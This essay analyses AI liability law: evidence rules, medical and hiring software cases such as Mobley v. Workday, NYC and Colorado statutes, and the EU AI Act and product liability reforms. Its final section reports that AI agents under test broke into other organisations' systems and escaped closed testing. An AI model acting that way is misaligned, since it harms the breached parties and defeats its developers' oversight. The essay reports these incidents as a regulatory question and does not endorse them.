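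Critics object to the proposed federal evidence rule for AI on different grounds. The American Bar Association called it redundant because the rules on expert testimony already cover sophisticated computer analysis, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) argued that it would encourage unreliable evidence. One version of this concern is that parties would stop hiring experts whom the other side could question. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this". She also suggested that the phrase "computer-generated conclusions" would be more precise, according to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*.

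Roth's argument is more convincing, because requiring proof that evidence is reliable can hardly make it easier to use evidence that currently needs no such proof. A stronger objection is that the problem may still be rare, since a judge can already exclude evidence that is more misleading than useful.

The federal committee on evidence rules voted 8 to 1 in May 2025 to publish the proposal for comment, with the Justice Department dissenting. The committee reviewed it again on 7 May 2026 (Furman, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, 2026) and decided not to send it forward. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The committee planned a small conference on the draft for the autumn. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported that by November officials were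 "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project, partly because they could not agree on how to define AI.

Utah's legislature enacted its own Rule 707 in 2026, although the state courts' evidence committee had put off new AI rules until the federal ones were ready. Utah Courts' *URE Meeting Minutes* (2026) record the complaint that the new rule largely repeats Rule 702. A cross-reference to that rule would have been tidier, but the repetition does little harm, and Utah's judges now have a test to apply.

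### Doctors and their tools

The drafters' example, a missed diagnosis, would arise in a malpractice suit. The patient must prove that a clinician gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have, and that this caused an injury. Suppose software marks a scan as clear and a radiologist signs it off, missing a visible tumour. The court asks what a competent radiologist would have seen. The software's result is part of the evidence, but it does not excuse the doctor.

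The standard can also come to require using a tool. In a 1932 case, a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats liable for cargo lost in a storm because the boats had no working radios to receive weather warnings, even though most tugs lacked them too. A hospital that does not use a cheap and reliable AI check could one day lose a case on the same reasoning.

Under device law, which covers the tool itself, the FDA regulates software intended to diagnose or treat disease. It applied the same law to 23andMe's DNA tests. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians, if they can review the basis for each recommendation and do not have to rely mainly on the software. The exemption assumes that a clinician will catch mistakes, and it does not cover software that advises patients.

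FDA review can limit product liability, the counterpart of malpractice law for manufacturers. In 2008 the Supreme Court held that the agency's strictest form of approval preempts most state-law claims about a device's safety. Most AI devices reach the market through a less demanding process, which generally leaves patients free to sue. The manufacturer may still have a defence if it properly warned the doctor, since courts often hold the doctor responsible for passing the warning on.

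Suppose a man asks a general-purpose chatbot about his chest pain and it tells him to rest. No doctor has treated him, so there is nobody to sue for malpractice. The FDA's authority depends on intended use, and the developer can point to a disclaimer in its terms of service that the product does not diagnose disease. His family could bring an ordinary injury claim, as the parents of the young woman with epilepsy did, but only after the harm. Evans would extend some of the duties of doctors to the companies behind medical software. That would help less with this developer than with companies that set out to offer medical advice.

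### When nobody holds a licence

Courts already face a version of this problem when people without lawyers use chatbots. These litigants account for 885 of the 1,492 American decisions in Vaquill's count, far more than lawyers do. Rule 11 applies to them too, and in 2025 a federal court in Mississippi ordered one to pay Amazon's costs of responding to fabricated citations. But they have no licence to lose and often little money. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found that New York judges were not imposing large fines on them. This is reasonable, because someone who cannot afford a lawyer may have no other help and little chance of spotting a fake case.

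Professional law works best when a licensed person makes the final decision. That person has trained for years and can lose their livelihood, and a licensing board can act on a complaint before anyone is injured. The risk of losing a livelihood doesn't apply to a chatbot. States have responded in opposite ways to the use of chatbots in medicine.

An Illinois law signed in August 2025 forbids anyone to offer therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for tasks such as scheduling and notes, but they need the client's written consent if it records or transcribes a session. They may not let it talk to clients as a therapist or make treatment decisions on its own. The state department that licenses therapists can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

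The department can easily apply this rule to a company that advertises an "AI therapist". Applying it to a general assistant will be much harder, since a user may discuss depression with the assistant every night although nobody sells it as therapy. The law also exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy. The law could therefore remove products that clinicians helped to design, while their former users turn to general chatbots that no clinician has examined. A comparison with neighbouring states could help to show whether this has happened.

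Utah chose to supervise the systems. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax a state rule for one company in return for safeguards and data. In January 2026 the state announced such a trial with Doctronic, whose system renews prescriptions for about 190 common drugs without a doctor approving each renewal. The list excludes opioid painkillers and drugs for attention disorders. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, and the system is supposed to refer uncertain cases to a person. The company also obtained malpractice insurance that covers the system.

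Renewals are a sensible place to start, because a doctor has already chosen the drug and patients who run out of it may become ill. But checking 250 renewals can reveal only fairly common errors. Even if the doctors found no serious mistakes in them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2%. Utah would need to keep checking a sample after the first 250 to find rarer mistakes.

The insurance addresses the risk that the company could not pay an injured patient. Utah can also end the agreement, which serves as a substitute for professional discipline but affects far more patients than suspending a doctor, whose patients can usually find another. Withdrawing permission after one bad prescription renewal would cut off every patient using the system on the same day, and if the state hesitated for that reason, the same error could reach many more people. Utah would have more options if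 its agreements let officials suspend a single class of drugs, or require a doctor's approval again, while the company corrected the fault.

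## Automated hiring decisions

Unlike lawyers and doctors, recruiters usually have no licence to lose for trusting bad software, so job applicants depend on discrimination law or on rules written for the software itself. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018) describes a British medical school that built a program in the 1980s to sort its applications. The school trained the program on earlier admissions decisions, in which staff had discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background, and the program did the same without anyone having to intend it.

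The United States has tried three approaches to hiring software: the general ban on employment discrimination, a New York City rule on hiring tools, and a Colorado statute covering automated decisions in many fields.

### Discrimination without intent

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to discriminate by race, sex, religion or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when a neutral-looking practice excludes one group much more often than another without good reason. Other federal statutes cover age and disability, and GINA added genetic information in 2008.

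Suppose 200 men and 100 women apply for a job, and a program passes 120 of the men and 40 of the women to a recruiter. The selection rates are 60% and 40%, and dividing the lower by the higher gives 0.67. Federal guidelines in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024) generally treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.8, as a sign of adverse impact. At least 48 women would have to pass for the ratio to reach 0.8.

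The ratio does not reflect the number of applicants. If six of ten men and four of ten women pass, the ratio is again 0.67, but a gap like that could easily be due to chance. In the larger example, chance would produce such a gap only about once in a thousand.

An employer with a low ratio can still defend the practice as related to the job and necessary for the business, according to *Help Wanted, Screened by Algorithms*, an article from the University of Miami's law review. The applicant can still win by identifying an alternative that would have served the employer as well with less disparate impact, and that the employer refused to adopt. If the job requires a welding certificate that 60% of the male applicants and 40% of the female applicants hold, a program that checks perfectly for the certificate falls below the guideline but is probably lawful. To produce equal selection rates, it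 would have to pass people without the certificate or reject people who have it. Curl and Rozenshtein note that researchers have counted at least 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, many of them incompatible with one another. Disparate impact law doesn't choose one in advance, because it requires the employer to justify the disparity.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. Employers use Workday's software to collect and screen job applications. Mobley said he had applied for 80 to 100 jobs through the platform and been rejected every time. A suit against any one of those employers would have covered only one rejection.

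The discrimination statutes apply to employers and employment agencies, and Workday said it was neither. The court dismissed Mobley's first complaint, which had called the company an employment agency. He amended it to argue that Workday also acted as the employers' agent, and Judge Rita Lin accepted that theory in July 2024. The statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and an appeals court had held in 1984 that an agent can be liable for performing employers' traditional functions. Epstein Becker Green's *California District Court Rules That Software Vendor Is Subject to Title VII* quotes Lin's warning that treating software and human decision-makers differently "would potentially gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". Before the hearing, she had asked who would be liable if a vendor knowingly sold a tool that rejected every applicant from historically Black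 colleges.

Judge Lin dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination, because knowing that a tool has a bad effect is not the same as intending it. The disparate impact claim survived. The ruling adapted general law without needing a definition of AI, though other courts are free to disagree.

In *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* (2025), Judge Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California provisionally allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants aged 40 or over could choose to join. She reasoned that they all shared the question of whether Workday's system disadvantages older applicants, however much weight each employer gives its scores. More than 15,000 people have joined.

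The age claim then raised an older dispute over whether the age discrimination statute protects job applicants, as well as employees, from disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have held that it protects only employees. In March 2026 Lin ruled that it also protects applicants (HR Dive, 2026), and in July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately. Applicants with identical evidence can therefore have different rights depending on where they sue, whether or not the employer used AI.

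Her June ruling allowed claims under California's discrimination statute. Applicants who live outside the state may also be able to rely on that statute, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters.

Getting evidence has been harder than finding a legal theory. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand over the results of its own bias tests. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that attorney-client privilege protected the results because the company's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. The judge also found that Workday did not control its customers' records of applicants. The plaintiffs can seek those records from the employers, but some employers have told them to ask Workday.

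On 10 November 2026, Workday asked Judge Lin to break up the age collective and to reject wider classes that might include millions of applicants. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), the company argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of the people who joined. Customers choose whether to switch the features on, and recruiters decide whom to reject. Workday adds that the plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not.

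That comparison is weaker than it sounds, because it relies on the plaintiffs' own declarations. Most job applications end in rejection or silence whatever software the employer uses, so even a substantial bias might not show up in such a list. A more damaging point, which Workday raises, is that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the plaintiffs obtained do not record it. Without some measure of applicants' ages, such as graduation dates, nobody can calculate the selection rates on which the claim depends.

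Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

### When the government stops enforcing

The federal government at first supported Mobley. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how the existing statute applied to AI hiring tools, and the agency later filed a brief supporting him. But in April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate impact cases low priority. That September, the EEOC told its staff to close all disparate impact investigations.

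One of them concerned Leah Cross, an Amazon delivery driver who said that the company's quotas left no time for toilet breaks and that this affected women more. She challenged the EEOC's policy in court. Maatman and his co-authors report that a judge dismissed the case in November 2025 because she had no standing to challenge the agency's enforcement choices, and suggested that she sue Amazon herself. Suing is realistic for 15,000 people with a shared claim and experienced lawyers, but much less so for one applicant who only suspects that a program rejected her.

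In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and concluded that the EEOC's disparate impact guidelines, which contain the four-fifths rule, were unconstitutional. It reasoned that employers who fear liability for unequal results may choose people by race to even out the numbers. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) points out that the opinion lacks the force of law, so workers can still sue. The EEOC has since asked the White House to review a proposal to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

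As with the FTC's reversal over Rytr, the officials changed without any change to the statute. Title VII depends less on the government than a law that only an agency can enforce, because private parties can also sue under it. But applicants, unlike the EEOC, cannot demand an employer's records before a lawsuit.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, addresses this lack of information. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The auditor calculates selection rates and ratios like the 0.67 above, by sex and by race or ethnicity. The audits do not cover age or disability, so they would not have supplied the figure missing from *Mobley*.

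The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.67 and keep using the tool. Title VII still applies, however, and the published figure could help a rejected applicant to sue. Providing such evidence may be the law's main contribution. In *Mobley*, the bias tests stayed secret partly because Workday had not submitted the data to a regulator, but a company can hardly claim privilege for figures it has to post on its website.

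Few employers have posted the required audit reports or notices to candidates. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) reports that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (less than 5%) and notices from 13.

The students could not tell how many of the others were breaking the law. Some employers may not have used automated screening at all. Under the city's rules, a tool counts only if its output is the sole criterion, outweighs every other criterion or can overrule a human conclusion. An employer that says its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several can decide that the law does not apply, and it does not have to publish that decision or its reasons. An outsider finds nothing posted whether the employer has no screening tool, has a tool outside the definition or is ignoring the law. If Workday is right that its customers'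 recruiters make the decisions, many of those customers' tools would fall outside the definition.

The city can investigate what outsiders cannot see, but it has done little. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, notes that penalties run to $1,500 per violation per day and that the state comptroller audited the law's enforcement in December 2025. The city's consumer and worker protection department had received only two complaints about hiring tools in two years. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies. Operators on the city's information line misdirected three-quarters of the auditors' test calls about hiring tools.

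Relying on complaints was a poor choice for this law. A candidate who never receives the notice has no reason to know that a tool was involved, so the employers who comply least are also the least likely to attract complaints. Shavell's point about victims who do not know what hurt them also applies to special rules, unless an official actively looks for violations.

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado tried a much broader approach with its AI Act, which the governor signed in May 2024. The Act covered "high-risk" systems used for important decisions in eight fields, including education, employment, financial services, healthcare and housing. Developers and deployers (the businesses that used their systems) had to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Deployers also needed a risk management programme and regular impact assessments. They had to tell people when a system helped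 make a decision about them, explain a refusal, and let them correct wrong data and appeal. Only the attorney general could enforce the Act.

Much of this was new. Title VII does not entitle a rejected applicant to an explanation or require an employer to examine a tool before using it. Other general laws sometimes offer similar protections. In California, applicants are suing Eightfold AI, which ranks job candidates, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970. They argue that its rankings are consumer reports, which would give them a right to see and dispute the information. If they win, the Act will give applicants some of the protections that Colorado tried to create for hiring.

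The Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but businesses complained about the cost and uncertainty, and in August 2025 the legislature postponed it to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that an AI model is a form of expression that the First Amendment protects. The Justice Department joined the case on 24 April, the first time it had intervened against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026).

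The department relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. In *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, Cooper, Weaver and colleagues describe two objections: that the Act compelled developers to discriminate, and that it let them discriminate to promote diversity. Colorado could have answered the second by deleting an exemption for systems that increase diversity. The first reaches much further, because it is that a duty to avoid unequal results forces companies to take account of race and sex. The department made essentially the same argument about the Title VII guidelines six weeks later. If courts accept it, general discrimination law will be as open to challenge as Colorado's special statute.

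No court ruled on either objection. On 27 April xAI and Colorado's attorney general agreed to an order that postponed the company's request for an injunction and, in effect, blocked enforcement of the Act. The legislature then repealed the Act and replaced it with SB 189, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Under the order, xAI can renew its challenge after the state finishes writing rules for the new law, as McDermott's *Colorado AI bill signed after predecessor's enforcement blocked* explains.

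The replacement keeps the duties to tell people that AI was involved in a decision and to explain its role afterwards, but drops the duty to examine the system for discrimination. Yellow Scene, a local magazine, objects that this shifts the burden from the company to the individual. It does, but the remaining duties still have some value. An applicant who learns that a program helped to reject her can look for others in the same position and bring a claim under general law. Mobley could do this only because he had applied for so many jobs. However, she will not have the audit figure that would show whether the claim is worth bringing.

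The 2024 Act never applied to any decision, so there is no evidence of how much discrimination it would have prevented. In spring 2026, Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026) still advised employers to prepare as though the Act would take effect on 30 June. Employers that followed this sensible advice paid to prepare for duties that the state then abolished.

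### Which laws are "generally applicable"?

The difference between general law and special rules may now determine which state laws survive. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on enforcing state laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order directing the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy, and asking for a bill to preempt them. The order cannot repeal a state law, but it led to the Justice Department's intervention in Colorado, and Congress could still pass a ban.

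A ban on every state law affecting AI would also stop a state from applying its ordinary fraud or discrimination statutes to a company that used software. Drafters have therefore made exceptions for "generally applicable" laws. The phrase has other meanings in constitutional law. In cases about religious freedom, courts ask whether a law allows exceptions that undermine its equal treatment of everyone. In cases about newspapers, they ask whether a law singles out the press. Neither test settles whether a general statute is still "generally applicable" after a legislature amends it to mention AI.

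The House bill came closest to defining a generally applicable law. It exempted a requirement under such a law if the law imposed it "in the same manner" on other systems with comparable functions. A later Senate draft added that the law must not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, so judges would have had to weigh the burden of each existing statute. The House wording would probably have sorted hiring laws as follows.

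| Law | What it does | Spared? |
|---|---|---|
| A state's ordinary ban on hiring discrimination | Covers every method of choosing staff | Yes |
| Connecticut's SB 5, in force since October 2026 | Stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims | Probably, because the underlying duty is general |
| Illinois's 2024 amendment to its civil rights statute | Bans discriminatory uses of AI in employment and requires notice of AI use | The ban probably, the notice probably not |
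| New York City's Local Law 144 | Requires audits and notices for automated tools | Probably not |
| Colorado's SB 189 | Requires notices and explanations for automated decisions | Probably not |

The uncertain cases are mostly amendments to general law, which is unfortunate because such amendments are often the most modest way to deal with a new technology. Connecticut's provision only confirms that an employer remains responsible for its decisions, yet a company could argue that any sentence containing the words "artificial intelligence" regulates AI. A state worried about preemption would be safer leaving those words out. It could require employers to give notice and an explanation whenever they reject someone based on a score, whether the score came from a neural network, a spreadsheet or a paper personality test. That rule would also be fairer to applicants, since a bad paper test can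 exclude them just as unjustly as AI can.

### Judging new rules sector by sector

European lawyers have debated for years how broad such rules should be. In a study for the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, the Dutch law professor Zuiderveen Borgesius thought that discrimination and data protection law could deal with much of the problem if governments enforced them better. But he also found a gap that better enforcement would not close. Discrimination law protects listed characteristics, such as race and sex, and a program can sort people into new categories that match none of them.

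Hiring software might learn to reject people who apply after midnight. If those applicants are no more likely than others to be women, older or members of a minority, the software could select people from every group at the same rate, and nobody would have a discrimination claim. The rejections could still be unfair, particularly if many employers used the same software and so rejected the same people.

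He concluded that additional rules were probably necessary, but that regulating AI in general was the wrong approach because its uses are too varied and different values matter in each sector. In the case of the midnight applicants, a hiring rule could require employers to show that a criterion is relevant to the job. The same rule would make little sense for a car insurer, which has to predict accidents and might have good evidence that people who drive after midnight have more of them. The European Union has since applied one set of duties to high-risk uses of AI in hiring and several other fields.

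Colorado's experience gives his argument some support. A single statute for eight fields had to use general phrases such as "reasonable care", which gave a landlord or a hospital little guidance, and businesses in all eight had a reason to oppose it. New York City wrote the kind of narrow rule he favoured, but the rule achieved little because employers could decide privately that they were exempt and the city hardly checked. The city could correct both faults without extending the law to other sectors. It could cover every tool that scores candidates, whatever weight recruiters say they give the score, and require employers to file their audits with the department, which would then know which employers had not filed.

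## The European Union: a special statute and an amended general one

Colorado repealed its broad AI statute before anyone had to obey it, but the European Union (EU) kept a broader one. The EU also rewrote its general law on defective products and tried to make negligence claims over AI easier to prove. The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed all three measures between April 2021 and September 2022, and all but the negligence measure became law.

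### A statute built around uses

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an official guide to the statute, justifies it mainly by the opacity of AI systems, which makes it hard to judge whether an employer or a benefits office treated someone unfairly. The Commission accepts that existing law gives some protection but considers it insufficient. Opacity is a good reason to make employers explain their decisions, but a weaker one for new rules on surgical robots, which manufacturers already had to test under EU device law.

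Most of the Act's duties depend on what a system is for.

| Part of the Act | Examples | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practices | Social scoring, emotion recognition at work | Complete ban | February 2025 |
| High-risk uses | CV sorting, credit scoring, exam marking | Risk management, data checks, documentation, human oversight | December 2027 (originally August 2026) |
| High-risk products | AI safety components in medical devices | Much the same, as part of existing product checks | August 2028 (originally August 2027) |
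| General-purpose models | The models behind ChatGPT and Claude | Documentation for all, risk assessment for the most powerful | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |

A company that sells CV-sorting software will have the high-risk duties for that product, but not for one that sorts holiday photographs. For systems with limited risks, such as ordinary chatbots, companies mainly have to disclose that the system is AI, and they have no new duties for most other software.

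The Commission's 2021 draft had no separate rules for general-purpose models, which did not clearly fit the draft because they have no single intended purpose. National governments added provisions on general-purpose AI in their negotiating position of December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament proposed its own duties for such models in June 2023. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding duties. The compromise reached in December 2023 gave general-purpose models a separate chapter of the Act, with two levels of duty.

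The stricter level covers models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Engineers often estimate this number by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values a model learns) and the number of tokens (the word fragments it learns from). A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the limit. With 20 trillion tokens it would need 1.2 × 10^25, which is over the limit, though the two models might behave almost identically. Wang and Barocas distrust proxies of this kind. The Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it, which reduces the problem but leaves developers less certain about their duties.

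### Software becomes a product

The EU's general law on defective products dates from 1985. It requires an injured person to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not that the producer was careless. Lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces that law and makes clear that software is a product, whether it runs on the customer's phone or on the supplier's computers. The change applies to both oven timers and neural networks, so courts do not need to decide what counts as AI. The directive excludes free, open-source software that nobody supplies as part of a business.

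Suppose Marta, who has diabetes, pays for an app that uses AI to calculate her insulin doses. The company updates the app, and the next day it recommends 12 units when she needs 4. She loses consciousness, spends a week in hospital and loses €20,000 in earnings.

| Issue in Marta's claim | 1985 rules | Revised rules |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the app is a product | Disputed | Yes |
| Access to the company's records | Depends on national law | A court can order disclosure once her claim is plausible |
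| The company withholds the records | Depends on national law | The court presumes a defect |
| Whether the defect caused her injury | Marta must prove it | The court presumes it if such a defect typically causes such an injury |
| The system is too complex for her to prove her case | She may lose | The court can presume the defect, the causal link or both if she shows they are likely |
| The fault arrived in an update | The company can argue that the app was safe when sold | That argument fails, because the company controls the updates |

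The company can rebut each presumption, for example with logs showing that Marta typed in the wrong blood sugar reading. In most countries it can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This defence may matter a good deal for AI, because AI systems often surprise their developers.

Even so, the amendment deals with several supposedly exceptional features of AI without a special regime. It makes claims easier to prove when a system is opaque and extends responsibility to later updates. It also settles whether software is a product, which American courts are still deciding case by case.

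The revised directive may not cover wrong advice from general-purpose chatbots. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader injured after following a newspaper column, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours when the author had meant minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. The revised directive also does not count information as a product. If a chatbot had told Marta to take 12 units, its maker could argue that information, not a product, had injured her. She could reply that the software composed the advice and that software is a product. Her argument seems stronger, since the newspaper only printed an author's mistake, but the directive's text does not settle the question.

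The European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* explains that the new rules apply to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will therefore use both sets of rules for years, and may have to decide whether a heavily updated app is still the old product. Member states must write the directive into national law by the same date. If Marta's country misses the deadline, she generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, but her judge would have to interpret the old national law as consistently with the directive as that law's wording allows.

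### The proposal that failed

The revised directive lets people claim compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. It does not cover losing a job or a loan because of a biased program. The Commission had proposed the AI Liability Directive for such cases in September 2022.

That proposal would have left each country's negligence law in place but changed how claimants proved their cases. For example, a woman might be rejected by CV-sorting software whose developer had neglected its duty under the AI Act to check the training data. If the neglect was reasonably likely to have influenced the software's output, the court would have presumed that it did. She would still have had to prove that the output caused her loss. A court could also have ordered the company to disclose evidence about a high-risk system.

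In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no foreseeable agreement, and it did so later that year. Axel Voss, the German member of the European Parliament who led work on the text, called this a strategic mistake. Consumer and digital rights groups also objected, because claimants would still face 27 different national laws. Industry groups had argued that the AI Act and the revised product rules were enough.

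Job applicants lost less than it appears, because EU discrimination law already shifts the burden of proof to the employer once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination. But those facts are hard to get. In 2012 the Court of Justice ruled that a rejected applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, though a judge could take the employer's silence into account. The power to order disclosure would have helped her more than the presumption. National legislatures could still give courts that power for all hiring, automated or manual, which would be fairer than limiting it to AI.

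### What the Act cost before it applied

In 2021 the Commission estimated that the high-risk duties would add €6,000 to €7,000 to the cost of an average system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking compliance. Together these come to roughly 5% to 9% of the system's price. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the proposal, put the total cost to the European economy at €31 billion over five years. Researchers who had worked on the Commission's cost study replied that the think tank had applied the costs of high-risk systems to far too much of the AI market and had assumed that companies did none of the required work already.

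For those reasons, the critics' total was probably much too high. But the Commission assumed in its figures that technical standards and bodies able to certify compliance would be ready in time, and both were late. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, legislators acknowledged that the compliance burden was "heavier than expected" and blamed these delays.

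The Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Mondaq reported that negotiators had hoped to agree in April but disagreed about the regulated products. The postponement took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first duties would have applied. By then, a cautious company would already have paid for much of its preparation, as employers in Colorado had.

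The Omnibus also replaced a duty to ensure that staff understand AI with a weaker duty to support their training, and it simplified paperwork for smaller companies. It narrowed the definition of a safety component, so a feature that only adds convenience does not bring a machine under the high-risk rules. Part of the special regime also moves back into sector law, because AI in machinery will fall mainly under the EU's existing machinery law, which the Commission must amend to include equivalent protections.

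Another change lets more companies, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as records of ethnicity to test their systems for bias. General privacy law had made such tests legally risky. A special exception is reasonable because a company that is not allowed to record ethnicity cannot easily find out whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group.

The transitional rules give manufacturers a reason to release a product early and then avoid improving it. If a company sells the first unit of a high-risk model before the new duties start, it can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A final date for selling the old design would remove most of this incentive.

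The postponement also affects Marta. Under the revised product rules, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the injury in question. If her accident happens in 2027, she can invoke this presumption by showing a breach of device law, but not of the AI Act's high-risk duties, which will not yet apply to her app.

### The ban on "nudification" apps

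The Omnibus also added one prohibition. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the Act has since 2 December 2026 banned AI systems that create child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent.

The ban covers any app that a company designs for this purpose. A company that makes a general image generator breaks the rule only if such images are a foreseeable and repeatable result and the company has not taken reasonable precautions, such as filtering requests and correcting reported failures. This is a better approach than the FTC took in its first order against Rytr, which banned the review tool outright.

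Other laws already covered some of this conduct. A student who makes and shares a fake nude of a classmate may commit a crime, and the classmate may be able to sue for violation of privacy. But suing one student does little about an app with thousands of users, and victims may never discover who used it. The special rule adds a duty for the supplier, who can prevent many such images at once.

### A corrected rule or a premature one?

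The amendments can be evidence that the EU wrote a law it could correct. Legislators changed the dates before the duties applied, moved machinery to a more suitable law and responded to a harm that had spread since they passed the Act.

They can also be evidence that the EU legislated too early. The Commission designed the Act for systems with a known purpose, and legislators had to add general-purpose models during the negotiations. Slaughter and May (2026), a law firm, reports that suppliers of traditional data analysis software still struggle to tell whether their products meet even the basic definition of AI.

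For the high-risk duties, the second interpretation is more convincing. Legislators postponed them because the Act's deadline depended on standards nobody had finished, not because they had learned something new about AI. In November 2025 the Commission proposed starting the duties only after the necessary standards and guidance were available, with a final date in case they never were. Parliament and the national governments chose fixed dates instead, which are easier to plan for but could again arrive before the standards.

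The nudification ban supports the first interpretation. Legislators wrote it after seeing the harm, and they could describe the forbidden result precisely. But a ban like this could have been a short law of its own, without the rest of the AI Act.

The product liability reform was no quicker, taking more than four years from proposal to application. But the EU did not have to postpone it to wait for technical standards, because judges can decide whether an app was defective without a certification system. No court has yet decided a claim under the reform, so its benefits are still only predictions.

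### Models that escape before release

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can evaluate a model and fine the developer up to €15 million, or up to 3% of worldwide turnover if the developer's annual turnover exceeds €500 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

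Commentators disagree about whether the Commission can take a dangerous model off the market. Barry Scannell, an Irish technology lawyer, told MLex (2026) that it cannot and that fines are its strongest power. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, writes that the Commission can ask developers to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the Commission can fine a developer that refuses such a request. Whether a fine is enough to make the developer comply depends on how much it earns by keeping the model available.

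The Commission first sent questions to more than 30 AI companies about security, outside testing and how they monitor their models. It then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which AI agents under test had broken into other organisations' systems. According to a Euronews report described in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the Commission's AI Office found them insufficient. Soares adds that officials have acknowledged that OpenAI did not file a report the Act required about an earlier incident, in May.

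*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports, citing Bloomberg, that formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic could open in December 2026 or slip to January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' answers.

Any case may depend on the Act's exemption for research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market or into service. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose. If an agent escapes from a closed test, nobody planned a trial in the real world, so the exemption may still apply.

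The Commission argues that developers of the most powerful models must manage risks throughout a model's life, starting with its main training run. It also told MLex that internal use might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, replied that this was "not enough for legal certainty".

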